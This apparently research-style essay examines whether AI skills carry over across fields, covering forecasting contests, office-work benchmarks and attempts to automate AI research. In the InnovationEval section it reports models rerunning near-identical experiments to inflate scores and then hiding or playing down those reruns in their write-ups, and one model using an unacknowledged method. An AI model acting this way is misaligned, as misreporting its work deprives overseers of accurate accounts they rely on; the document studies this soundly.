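
Those 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects. None of the three improved significantly outside its own area. The copies trained on mathematics and programming got worse at a set of legal, medical, financial and fact-checking questions.

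The third version also got worse at those questions, although they were the closest to its training material, so mathematics may not have been the problem. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and a model that small may have learned too little law or medicine for any amount of reasoning practice to help. Results also varied widely around the average for the 18 models, from a loss of 28 points outside the training area to a gain of 24. Every question had a stored answer, so the study measured transfer from one checkable subject to another and didn't test work that is hard to check.

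The starting model seems to matter as much as the training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple theory. Assume that a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Let $S$ be the strategies that training most favours on problems resembling a new task, $M$ the strategies that work on the new task, and $P_0$ the model's probabilities before training. If training continues to its limit, then

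$$P(\text{the model picks a strategy that works}) = \frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)}$$

Suppose a model begins 50% of tasks by calculating, 30% by listing the possible cases, and 20% by asking what the other side wants. Mathematics training then rewards only the first two strategies, until the model never uses the third and uses the other two in the same ratio as before. On a loan-pricing task where only calculation works, the model's chance of picking a good strategy rises from 50% to 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. In a negotiation where only asking works, it falls from 20% to zero. Real training doesn't eliminate a strategy completely, but the example shows how the same training could help with one office task and harm another.

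The researchers also looked for such a shift in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may have used some of those strategies too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts.

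A model's familiarity with a subject may also explain why some subjects benefit more than others from training on different ones. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models got better at mathematics, programming and science when they practised other subjects, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mainly through direct practice. The internet has far more worked mathematics than worked logic puzzles, so a model may already have the mathematical skills and need only a little training to use them. If so, carry-over to management would depend on how much good management reasoning people have written down.

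Working habits may carry over to other work better than subject knowledge does. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks built by experts. Its scores rose on all six outside tests. On a test of software projects that take hours, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1 before the training. The evidence suggested the model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts. A habit of checking work before handing it in would help an accountant as much as a programmer, but it wouldn't help either of them judge whether a client's expansion plan is wise.

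### Why chat scores are weak evidence about strategy

The Arena-Hard scores depend heavily on which AI model judges the answers. When Yin and colleagues had a second AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score the same answers, the mathematics-trained model's score fell from 64.2 to 32.8, and the chat-trained model's fell from 79.4 to 40.5. Both judges gave the chat-trained model a higher score, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any score.

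Even a reliable ranking would be weak evidence of skill in management or strategy. The judge compares two answers to a single request and immediately picks the better one. It could detect that a plan for taking a supermarket chain abroad ignores exchange rates, but it couldn't determine whether customers would come. Managers also have to find out what the problem is, persuade people who disagree, and change course over months as the results come in, none of which appears in a single answer.

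Chat training also had an advantage on these tests. The reward model had learned which answers people tend to prefer, and the AI judge was making much the same kind of choice, so training to score well on the first also helped with the second. A test against real outcomes would be much better evidence, and forecasting provides one.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The largest AI companies train on many kinds of task and publish little about the mixture, so outsiders can't trace a particular skill to a particular kind of training, but they can compare the finished models across fields. In mathematics, Hu and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 100% on that year's AIME, a competition for American high-school students. About a year later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

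Forecasting is harder to check than mathematics, but every question eventually gets an answer. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, between AI systems and professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of ten professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better:

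| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson reports that the difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. The published figures imply a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either side could in fact have been a few points better. But a human lead of 20 points, like the one a year earlier, is well outside that margin. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Most of the AI systems were much weaker than the best, and a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals.

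The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test called ForecastBench, reached a similar result in July 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system came from the start-up Cassi AI. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the humans about a year of AI progress ahead and projected that AI would not catch up until November 2026.

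The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in *Not So Fast* that the questions about real-world events include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends largely on looking up data. Forecasters also see the current market price on questions that come from prediction markets, so they can do well by staying close to it. FutureEval gives a better comparison because people and machines answer the same new questions.

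Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close. On 20 August an AI system was leading the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament's scores don't depend on his opinion.

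Most of the improvement in AI forecasting seems to come from general progress rather than from work on forecasting alone. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, many of which are themselves built on general models. This is the strongest sign of carry-over in the leading models, but it isn't proof, because AI companies may have trained these models on forecasting questions.

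### Forecasts that would help with a decision

Alexander describes several kinds of forecast on which AI is weaker or hasn't been tested well. A company's board may want to know whether a rival will expand next year, but it also wants to know how entering a new country would affect profits, compared with staying at home. Answering the second question starts with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens.

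About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters. Their view is informed opinion, and the institute is working on a new measurement.

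A good conditional forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Companies may expand abroad mostly when their home market is booming, so those that expand will have higher profits even if expanding does nothing for them. A board deciding whether to expand needs a causal forecast, which separates the effect of its decision from the circumstances that led to it, but the board can observe only the result of the option it chooses.

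The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what difference the change makes. The game is much simpler than the real world, but researchers can use it to measure how far AI accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

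Progress in AI has also been hard to forecast. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecast was bad, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

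### Professional work

Scores on realistic office tasks are already high. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) gives October 2026 scores of 90.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 89.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval, a test that compares AI work with criteria written by experts. Both companies have since released stronger models. The scores measure how well the work meets those criteria, not the share of professionals the models outperform.

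In the same research, results depended heavily on the choice of test. A small model called WorkForge-A3B scored 73.6 on GDPval but completed only 12.4% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional jobs that require specialised software and several output files. The scores differ partly because these tasks are harder and partly because the 12.4% counts only tasks the model passed outright.

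Software maintainers would reject many of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests, and work that passes a test may not be good enough for an employer either. Medical question sets have a similar weakness. The questions Hu and colleagues used came with stored answers, and an exam question usually supplies the facts needed to reach the answer, whereas a doctor has to decide which facts to look for.

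### Is the gap closing?

How far AI forecasting lags behind AI mathematics and programming depends on the measure. One measure is performance against the best people. In short-range forecasting, AI went from 20 points behind the professionals to roughly level with them in about a year. Hu and colleagues noted that by 2025 models were already matching or beating top human competitors in some mathematics and programming contests. By this measure, forecasting was about a year behind.

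AI may be falling further behind in forecasting than in mathematics. During 2026, AI went from winning mathematics contests to proving theorems that no person had proved, while forecasting systems only caught up with people. If those systems clearly outperform professional forecasters during 2027, the lag will still be one year. The lag will have grown if they only match the professionals while AI keeps advancing in mathematics. However, they could also stay at that level because some events are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast better, and then the gap would be weak evidence about AI.

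Nobody can yet draw such a trend for ten-year strategy, because the full results of plans that models wrote in 2025 won't be known until 2035.

### Four explanations of the gap

AI might be weaker in some fields for at least four reasons, and each leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The tests can't register progress | New tests with finer scoring show gains that older ones missed |
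| AI companies have invested less | Progress follows spending, even between fields that are equally easy to check |
| Good practice material is missing | A few hundred well-made tasks produce a quick improvement |
| Feedback is missing | AI stays weak where nobody can score the outcome, whatever companies spend |

The first explanation is partly right. The AIME stopped being useful for comparing the best models once one of them scored 100%, although mathematical ability kept improving. GDPval may be close to the same point. The two leading models are one point apart, and a much smaller open model scores 82.4. A consultant's report can't earn more than full marks, even if it goes beyond anything the experts thought to ask for. Forecasting scores have no such ceiling at the human level, but they are noisy. With a margin of error of six points, an AI team that was truly three points better than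 the professionals would usually look level with them after one season. Halving that margin would take about four times as many questions. But none of this explains why the small model failed most of Agents' Last Exam, where it had plenty of room to improve.

Investment probably explains part of the unevenness too, since coding tools were an obvious product for AI companies, and management has much less training material and far fewer tests. But several start-ups work almost entirely on forecasting, and Alexander estimates that they are only six months ahead of the general models. That fairly small lead suggests a limit to this explanation, though extra effort might achieve more in a field that companies have neglected.

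There is a strong case that a lack of practice material limits AI at office work. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that builds analysis tasks with checkable answers from public sources that professionals use. Training the open model Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts at 400 of these tasks raised its pass rate from 6.7% to 21.3% on new tasks of the same kind, and from 29.6% to 51.9% on a separate test of financial work. Such large gains from so few tasks suggest that the model already had most of the ability it needed. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which covers training AI to operate computers, also describes the supply of checkable training data as the factor that limits progress.

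But these results can't separate the effects of missing material from those of missing feedback, because every task came with a way to check the answer. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) argues that the supply of good tasks limits AI agents more than the models do, and it counts a task as useful only if its outcome can be checked objectively. Developers can write 400 such tasks about company accounts, but not about whether a merger was the right decision.

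*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) offers a way to test the feedback explanation. It rates job tasks by how easily developers could build a training environment with a clear reward, on the assumption that AI will improve most where this is easy. If so, AI's progress across occupations over the next few years should match the ratings. The ratings count subjective work as trainable if someone can break it into checkable criteria, so they would not reflect any harm from bad rubrics. The investment explanation also often predicts the same pattern, because companies spend first where training is easy. Valuable jobs with low ratings will be the most informative cases, because rapid AI improvement at them would show that missing feedback was not the main obstacle.

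Conditional forecasting already gives the feedback explanation some support. AI did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and a conditional forecast is never scored if its condition doesn't come true. Confusion about what the questions meant could also explain the weaker results, and newer models may have overcome it. *Freeciv* could help test the feedback explanation, because replaying the game shows what would have happened after a different decision. Developers could train a model on thousands of replayed decisions and then test it on real policy experiments whose results it hasn't seen. If it improved on the real experiments, that would mean practice with fast feedback can build causal judgment that works elsewhere. If it improved only at the game, models would still need feedback on real decisions.

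## Does AI research itself give fast, reliable feedback?

AI research gives fast feedback on some questions and very little on others. A researcher can often find out within an hour whether code runs and whether a small experiment improved a score. It takes much longer to learn whether the improvement will hold in a full-sized model, or whether a model with a better score does more useful work. Automated researchers would need to be good at answering both kinds of question before they could work around the lack of feedback in fields such as strategy.

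### One idea from code to finished model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new optimizer, the rule that decides how to adjust a model's numbers after each batch of training text. The idea would go through roughly four stages, and the ranges here are only approximate:

| Stage | Feedback | Delay | Cost | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Tests pass or fail | Seconds to hours | Very low | The code runs but does something other than what the researcher meant |
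| Run a small experiment | A score | Under an hour to days | A few dollars to thousands | The gain is chance |
| Test it at larger scale | Scores from a series of bigger models | Days to months | Tens of thousands of dollars to many millions | The gain disappears at the next size |
| Judge the finished model | Reports from people who use it for real work | Months or more | A full training run | The score rose but the work didn't improve |

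The company Prime Intellect has given AI agents a well-known version of the second stage. The agents train a model with 124 million parameters and try to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. The agents start from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. Most of the winning improvements are to the optimizer.

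Even at this stage, results vary by chance, because each run starts from different random numbers. Say that a benchmark score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the new optimizer truly adds 0.25 points. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the gain takes

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84) \times 0.5}{0.25}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

runs with the old optimizer and 63 with the new one. That is affordable with tiny models, but nobody can train 126 full-sized ones. Chance can also flatter a useless idea. Someone who ran a worthless optimizer 20 times and reported only the best result would see an apparent gain of about 0.9 points.

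The third stage costs far more. OpenRSI, a research project with several university partners, is preparing a test in which agents train a series of models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters. One run takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, which would cost about $37,000 at $2 an hour. The run would take 96 days on eight chips but less than a day on a thousand, so a company with enough chips can get results sooner. These models are still much smaller than those leading companies sell.

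The researcher therefore has to extrapolate. Suppose the optimizer saves 20% of the compute at the smallest scale and 16% at ten times that scale. If every tenfold increase cuts the saving by a fifth, it will be about 8% at 10,000 times the original scale. If every tenfold increase cuts it by four percentage points, it will be 4%. But if the second measurement should have been 12%, the saving would be about 3% under the first assumption, and under the second the optimizer would use 12% more compute.

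Research taste matters most when testing an idea takes a lot of computing power. A company might try a thousand ideas on tiny models, choose ten to test at larger scale because it lacks the chips to test more, and put two in its next product. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article from Help Net Security, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of its researchers' time, and that a shortage of computing power could too.

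The last stage depends on how well scores predict useful work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models scored 65% on average against the group's rubrics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, and neither met the standard the group expects of an employee.

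### Can people or models predict which ideas will work?

Reliable predictions would let a company skip many of the expensive runs. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed people and models pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from published papers. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs, and could look up related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which also covered other areas.

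General models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up the same papers. So the trained model seems to have learned its advantage from the outcomes of past research. This is encouraging for automated AI research because it suggests that models can learn some research taste from an archive. AI companies have large private archives of their own experiments, which would have an advantage over published papers because papers mostly leave out failed ideas.

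The study tests only part of research taste, though. The models chose between two ideas that somebody already thought worth testing, and the outcome was a benchmark score, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict which gains would hold at full scale. The trained model was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had proposed.

People also misjudge ideas before trying them. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang gave 43 researchers ideas written by either human experts or an AI, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects. The AI's ideas had been rated higher than the human ones before anyone tried them, but their ratings fell significantly further afterward, and the AI's lead disappeared. A reward model trained on experts' first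 impressions would therefore have given higher scores to the wrong ideas.

### Asking AI to invent a training method

AI has done much worse in tests of independent research than in tests of programming. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models can make discoveries comparable to those of human researchers. Epoch chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

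Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. In the same training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. This is reward hacking on a small experiment, where feedback was fast but noisy. Owen and Bye had to check the work closely to find it, and such checking reduces the time an automated researcher would save.

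The test covered a single discovery, and the comparison probably put the models at a disadvantage. Epoch AI picked a human technique that had already succeeded, and published successes usually follow failed attempts. A typical human team with the same task and chips might also have found nothing. But a lack of good ideas can't fully explain the models' failure, because newer models that appeared to have memorized the SDPO paper also failed to match its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a partial version of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge.

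### Two open-ended research projects

InnovationEval gave the models a number to improve, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents do when they have to decide for themselves what evidence would answer a question. It used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission.

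The researchers had good reason not to rely on ordinary peer review. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. So even human AI researchers get noisy feedback on the quality of a finished project.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. They also dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

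A lack of feedback only partly explains these failures. The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and those reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, but they needed to redesign the research. A good human researcher knows when to start again. Practice with a quick automatic score may not teach that, because small changes usually keep raising the score.

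Two projects are a small sample, and the authors knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably didn't cause them.

### RSI Bench

Scale AI's RSI Bench, published on 2 December 2026, covers much more of the work and includes newer models. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to making a finished model run faster. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, explain that each task gives an agent a working method, or baseline, to improve with up to 12 hours of H100 time. The agent can check its progress on a practice test as often as it likes, but a hidden test decides the score:

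$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{baseline}}$$

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of problems. An agent that solves 74% has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points between the baseline and 100%, so it scores 71%. A result worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Common failures included stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts.

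These percentages measure progress toward a theoretical limit that may be out of reach, not shares of human ability. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as one example of such a limit. No model can reach it on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. On that scale, an excellent new optimizer that lowered the loss from 3.28 to 3.20 would close only 2.4% of the gap. This could partly explain the low pre-training score.

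Scores on such tests are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small models' scores on question-answering tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that agents' scores on this benchmark rose from 9.9% to 23.2% between two Anthropic models within about six months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

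METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI systems have sped up AI progress despite being weak independent researchers. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

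The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of the pace since October 2025, where 1 is the earlier pace:

| Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
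| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up because of reasoning models, which work through a problem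 at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, during METR's comparison period, so the arrival of these models alone can't explain an acceleration after October 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic did so to protect information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

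Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR had earlier criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, which it considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed (METR, 2026). Benchmark scores are better evidence than people's own estimates of how much faster they work.

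METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further over the next year, and several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### How a poor independent researcher can double the pace

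Consider a project that takes a human researcher ten weeks: six to write code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and four to choose the question, design the experiments and interpret the results. If AI makes the first part five times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the pace becomes

$$\frac{10}{6/5 + 4} \approx 1.9$$

times the old one. The same AI working alone would have to do the last four weeks' work too. If it chose a bad question or misread the results, all its fast engineering would be wasted. That is close to what happened to the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and it fits METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. In June 2026, in *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic likewise described Claude as equal to or better than skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment,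 but far behind them in judging which goals to choose.

This arithmetic also limits the gain. Even if AI did the first six weeks' work instantly, the project would still take four weeks, so it could go at most 2.5 times as fast. To exceed that, AI would have to take over some of the judgment or make it less important. Experiments that need little compute can make judgment less important, because someone who can test fifty ideas doesn't need to be as good at guessing the best five. They help much less with large training runs, since faster coding doesn't supply more chips.

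Output can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that this would more than double a researcher's output if the new code is as valuable as the old. But the new code may be less valuable. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before.

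Fast feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public records for seven optimisation problems, including the small-model training race and the chess program Stockfish. In August it found no clear speed-up in any of them, unlike in mathematics and the discovery of security flaws. All seven have quick or exact measures of success, so the lack of a clear speed-up had some other cause, perhaps that people had already found most of the easy improvements.

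### What benchmarks leave out

METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how these relate to broader ability in the world. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If none of the benchmarks tested long-term business strategy, the index would be the same whether Anthropic's models had become twice as good at it over the past year or hadn't improved at all.

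The index could also rise twice as fast without models becoming useful twice as fast. It has no natural unit, so ten points near the top could be worth more or less to a customer than ten points lower down. METR notes that Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

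Harder tests of the same kind would help measure research engineering, and perhaps research taste. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI research is checkable enough for AI to get very good at it, even though parts of it are slow. But getting good at AI research includes learning what to aim for, and researchers can aim only for improvements they can detect.

Suppose an automated researcher tries two changes to a model's training. The first improves the model's programming but makes its advice to managers slightly worse, while the second improves the advice and has no effect on programming. Within days, benchmarks would show a gain from the first change and none from the second, so the researcher would keep the first. After a thousand such choices, every score the company tracked would have gone up, but the model might be excellent at programming and give worse advice than it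 did at the start.

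## Must AI learn other professions by practising them in the world?

Reed thinks that automated researchers will run out of useful tests inside a data centre, and that AI systems will have to work in other professions before they can surpass the people in them. AI would then get better at each profession only as fast as companies could deploy it. Companies would have to find customers, see where the work goes wrong and persuade the customers to share their records.

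Reed argued in May 2026 that models get good only at what they practise, and that neither greater sample efficiency nor simulation can make up for missing data. For most work, companies have little for their models to practise on except writing about the work. The people who build a simulation don't know the right answers, and some answers don't exist until customers, voters or rivals have reacted.

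### Do models need practice at each job?

Reed starts with the unevenness of models' abilities. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet come nowhere near practising law and keep losing at tic-tac-toe. He also cites the start-up Mechanize, which says that one engineer spends a week on each of its training environments to fix one failure seen in a leading model. If practice at one task taught models many others, companies would have less reason to buy a separate fix for each failure.

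The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a similar point five months earlier in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He thought this approach was doomed if the companies were close to an AI that learned as people do, since a new employee can pick up Excel at work.

In the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel later debated the question with Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt guessed that most of a leading model's training tasks look very different from the work people give it. He thought models can do that work mostly because skills carry over from training, with help from a small amount of realistic practice. He pointed to essay writing, which has no automatic check but had improved a great deal between GPT-4 and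 Anthropic's Mythos. He found it hard to name any mental work at which AI hadn't improved.

Models may have improved across fields because skills learned on one task carry over to others, or because companies trained them on nearly everything. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra suggests measuring how well training on games and simulations carries over to messy tasks such as booking flights or making money. But a fair test has to use tasks that weren't in the training data, and outsiders can't ensure that for the leading models.

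Patel and Greenblatt also disagreed about how much progress depends on human experts. Patel credited much of it to the industry that turns expert judgment into training material. Greenblatt replied that AI companies probably spend ten to twenty times as much on computing as on data. He thought training environments had improved mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and because AI now does much of the work of building them. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. He's right that a small expense can be essential. But oil is essential because nothing can quickly replace it, and Greenblatt was claiming that AI can replace much of the experts' work.

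Greenblatt also expects uneven progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicts that AIs will do especially well in the short term on very large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He and Reed disagree about how far other work will fall behind.

### Writing about work and records of work

Programmers have put billions of lines of code online, and code is what a programmer has to produce. For most other jobs, Reed argues, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice, so training a model on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He writes that there is "no Github" (the site where programmers share code) for winning a knife fight or negotiating with the Houthis. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours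 of human labour, and he thinks most kinds of work are in that position now.

One of his examples is Dominion, a popular card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write convincingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it. This is good evidence that reading about a task doesn't teach a model to do it, but it doesn't show that the practice has to happen in the world. A developer could have copies of a model play each other millions of times inside a data centre.

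Many professions also leave records of their work, not just commentary on it. A hospital's files contain symptoms, test results, treatments and deaths, and a law firm keeps every draft of a contract along with any lawsuit that followed. Reed allows for this when he says that the data don't exist "at least not in a form" that companies can readily use. That qualification matters because turning messy files into training material is engineering, which automated researchers would probably do well. The remaining obstacle would be getting permission to use the files. Reed expects organisations with such records to gain bargaining power, and thinks Europe has many of these records because of its long history of science and industry.

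If a hospital agreed to share its files, an AI company could train its system on thousands of past cases before the system treated anyone. The files would still leave out much of what the doctors saw and said, and they wouldn't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

Reed also doubts that AI companies are good at improving sample efficiency. He cites analyses by Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gain in ability per unit of computing to better data and less to better algorithms. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data explained more of the improvement in pre-training.

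Patel, however, concludes that automating AI research should speed up improvements in data sets too. The public data sets had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text, and AI researchers can do both without experts from other fields. But filtering can only find good records that already exist, so a better filter won't reveal why companies' negotiations failed if none of them recorded the reasons.

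### Learning on the job

People also start new jobs without much relevant data, and good workers learn quickly. Greenblatt told Patel that developers could train an AI to do the same. They would build a huge number of simulated situations in which the AI has to work out what is going on, adapt to feedback and manage limited resources, and in which mistakes leave it worse off. The situations could be nothing like a chip factory, because the AI would be practising how to learn in an unfamiliar setting.

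The AI could then go to work at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, knowing little about TSMC's methods. It would learn them by something like in-context learning, in which a model uses what it reads during a task without any change to its weights.

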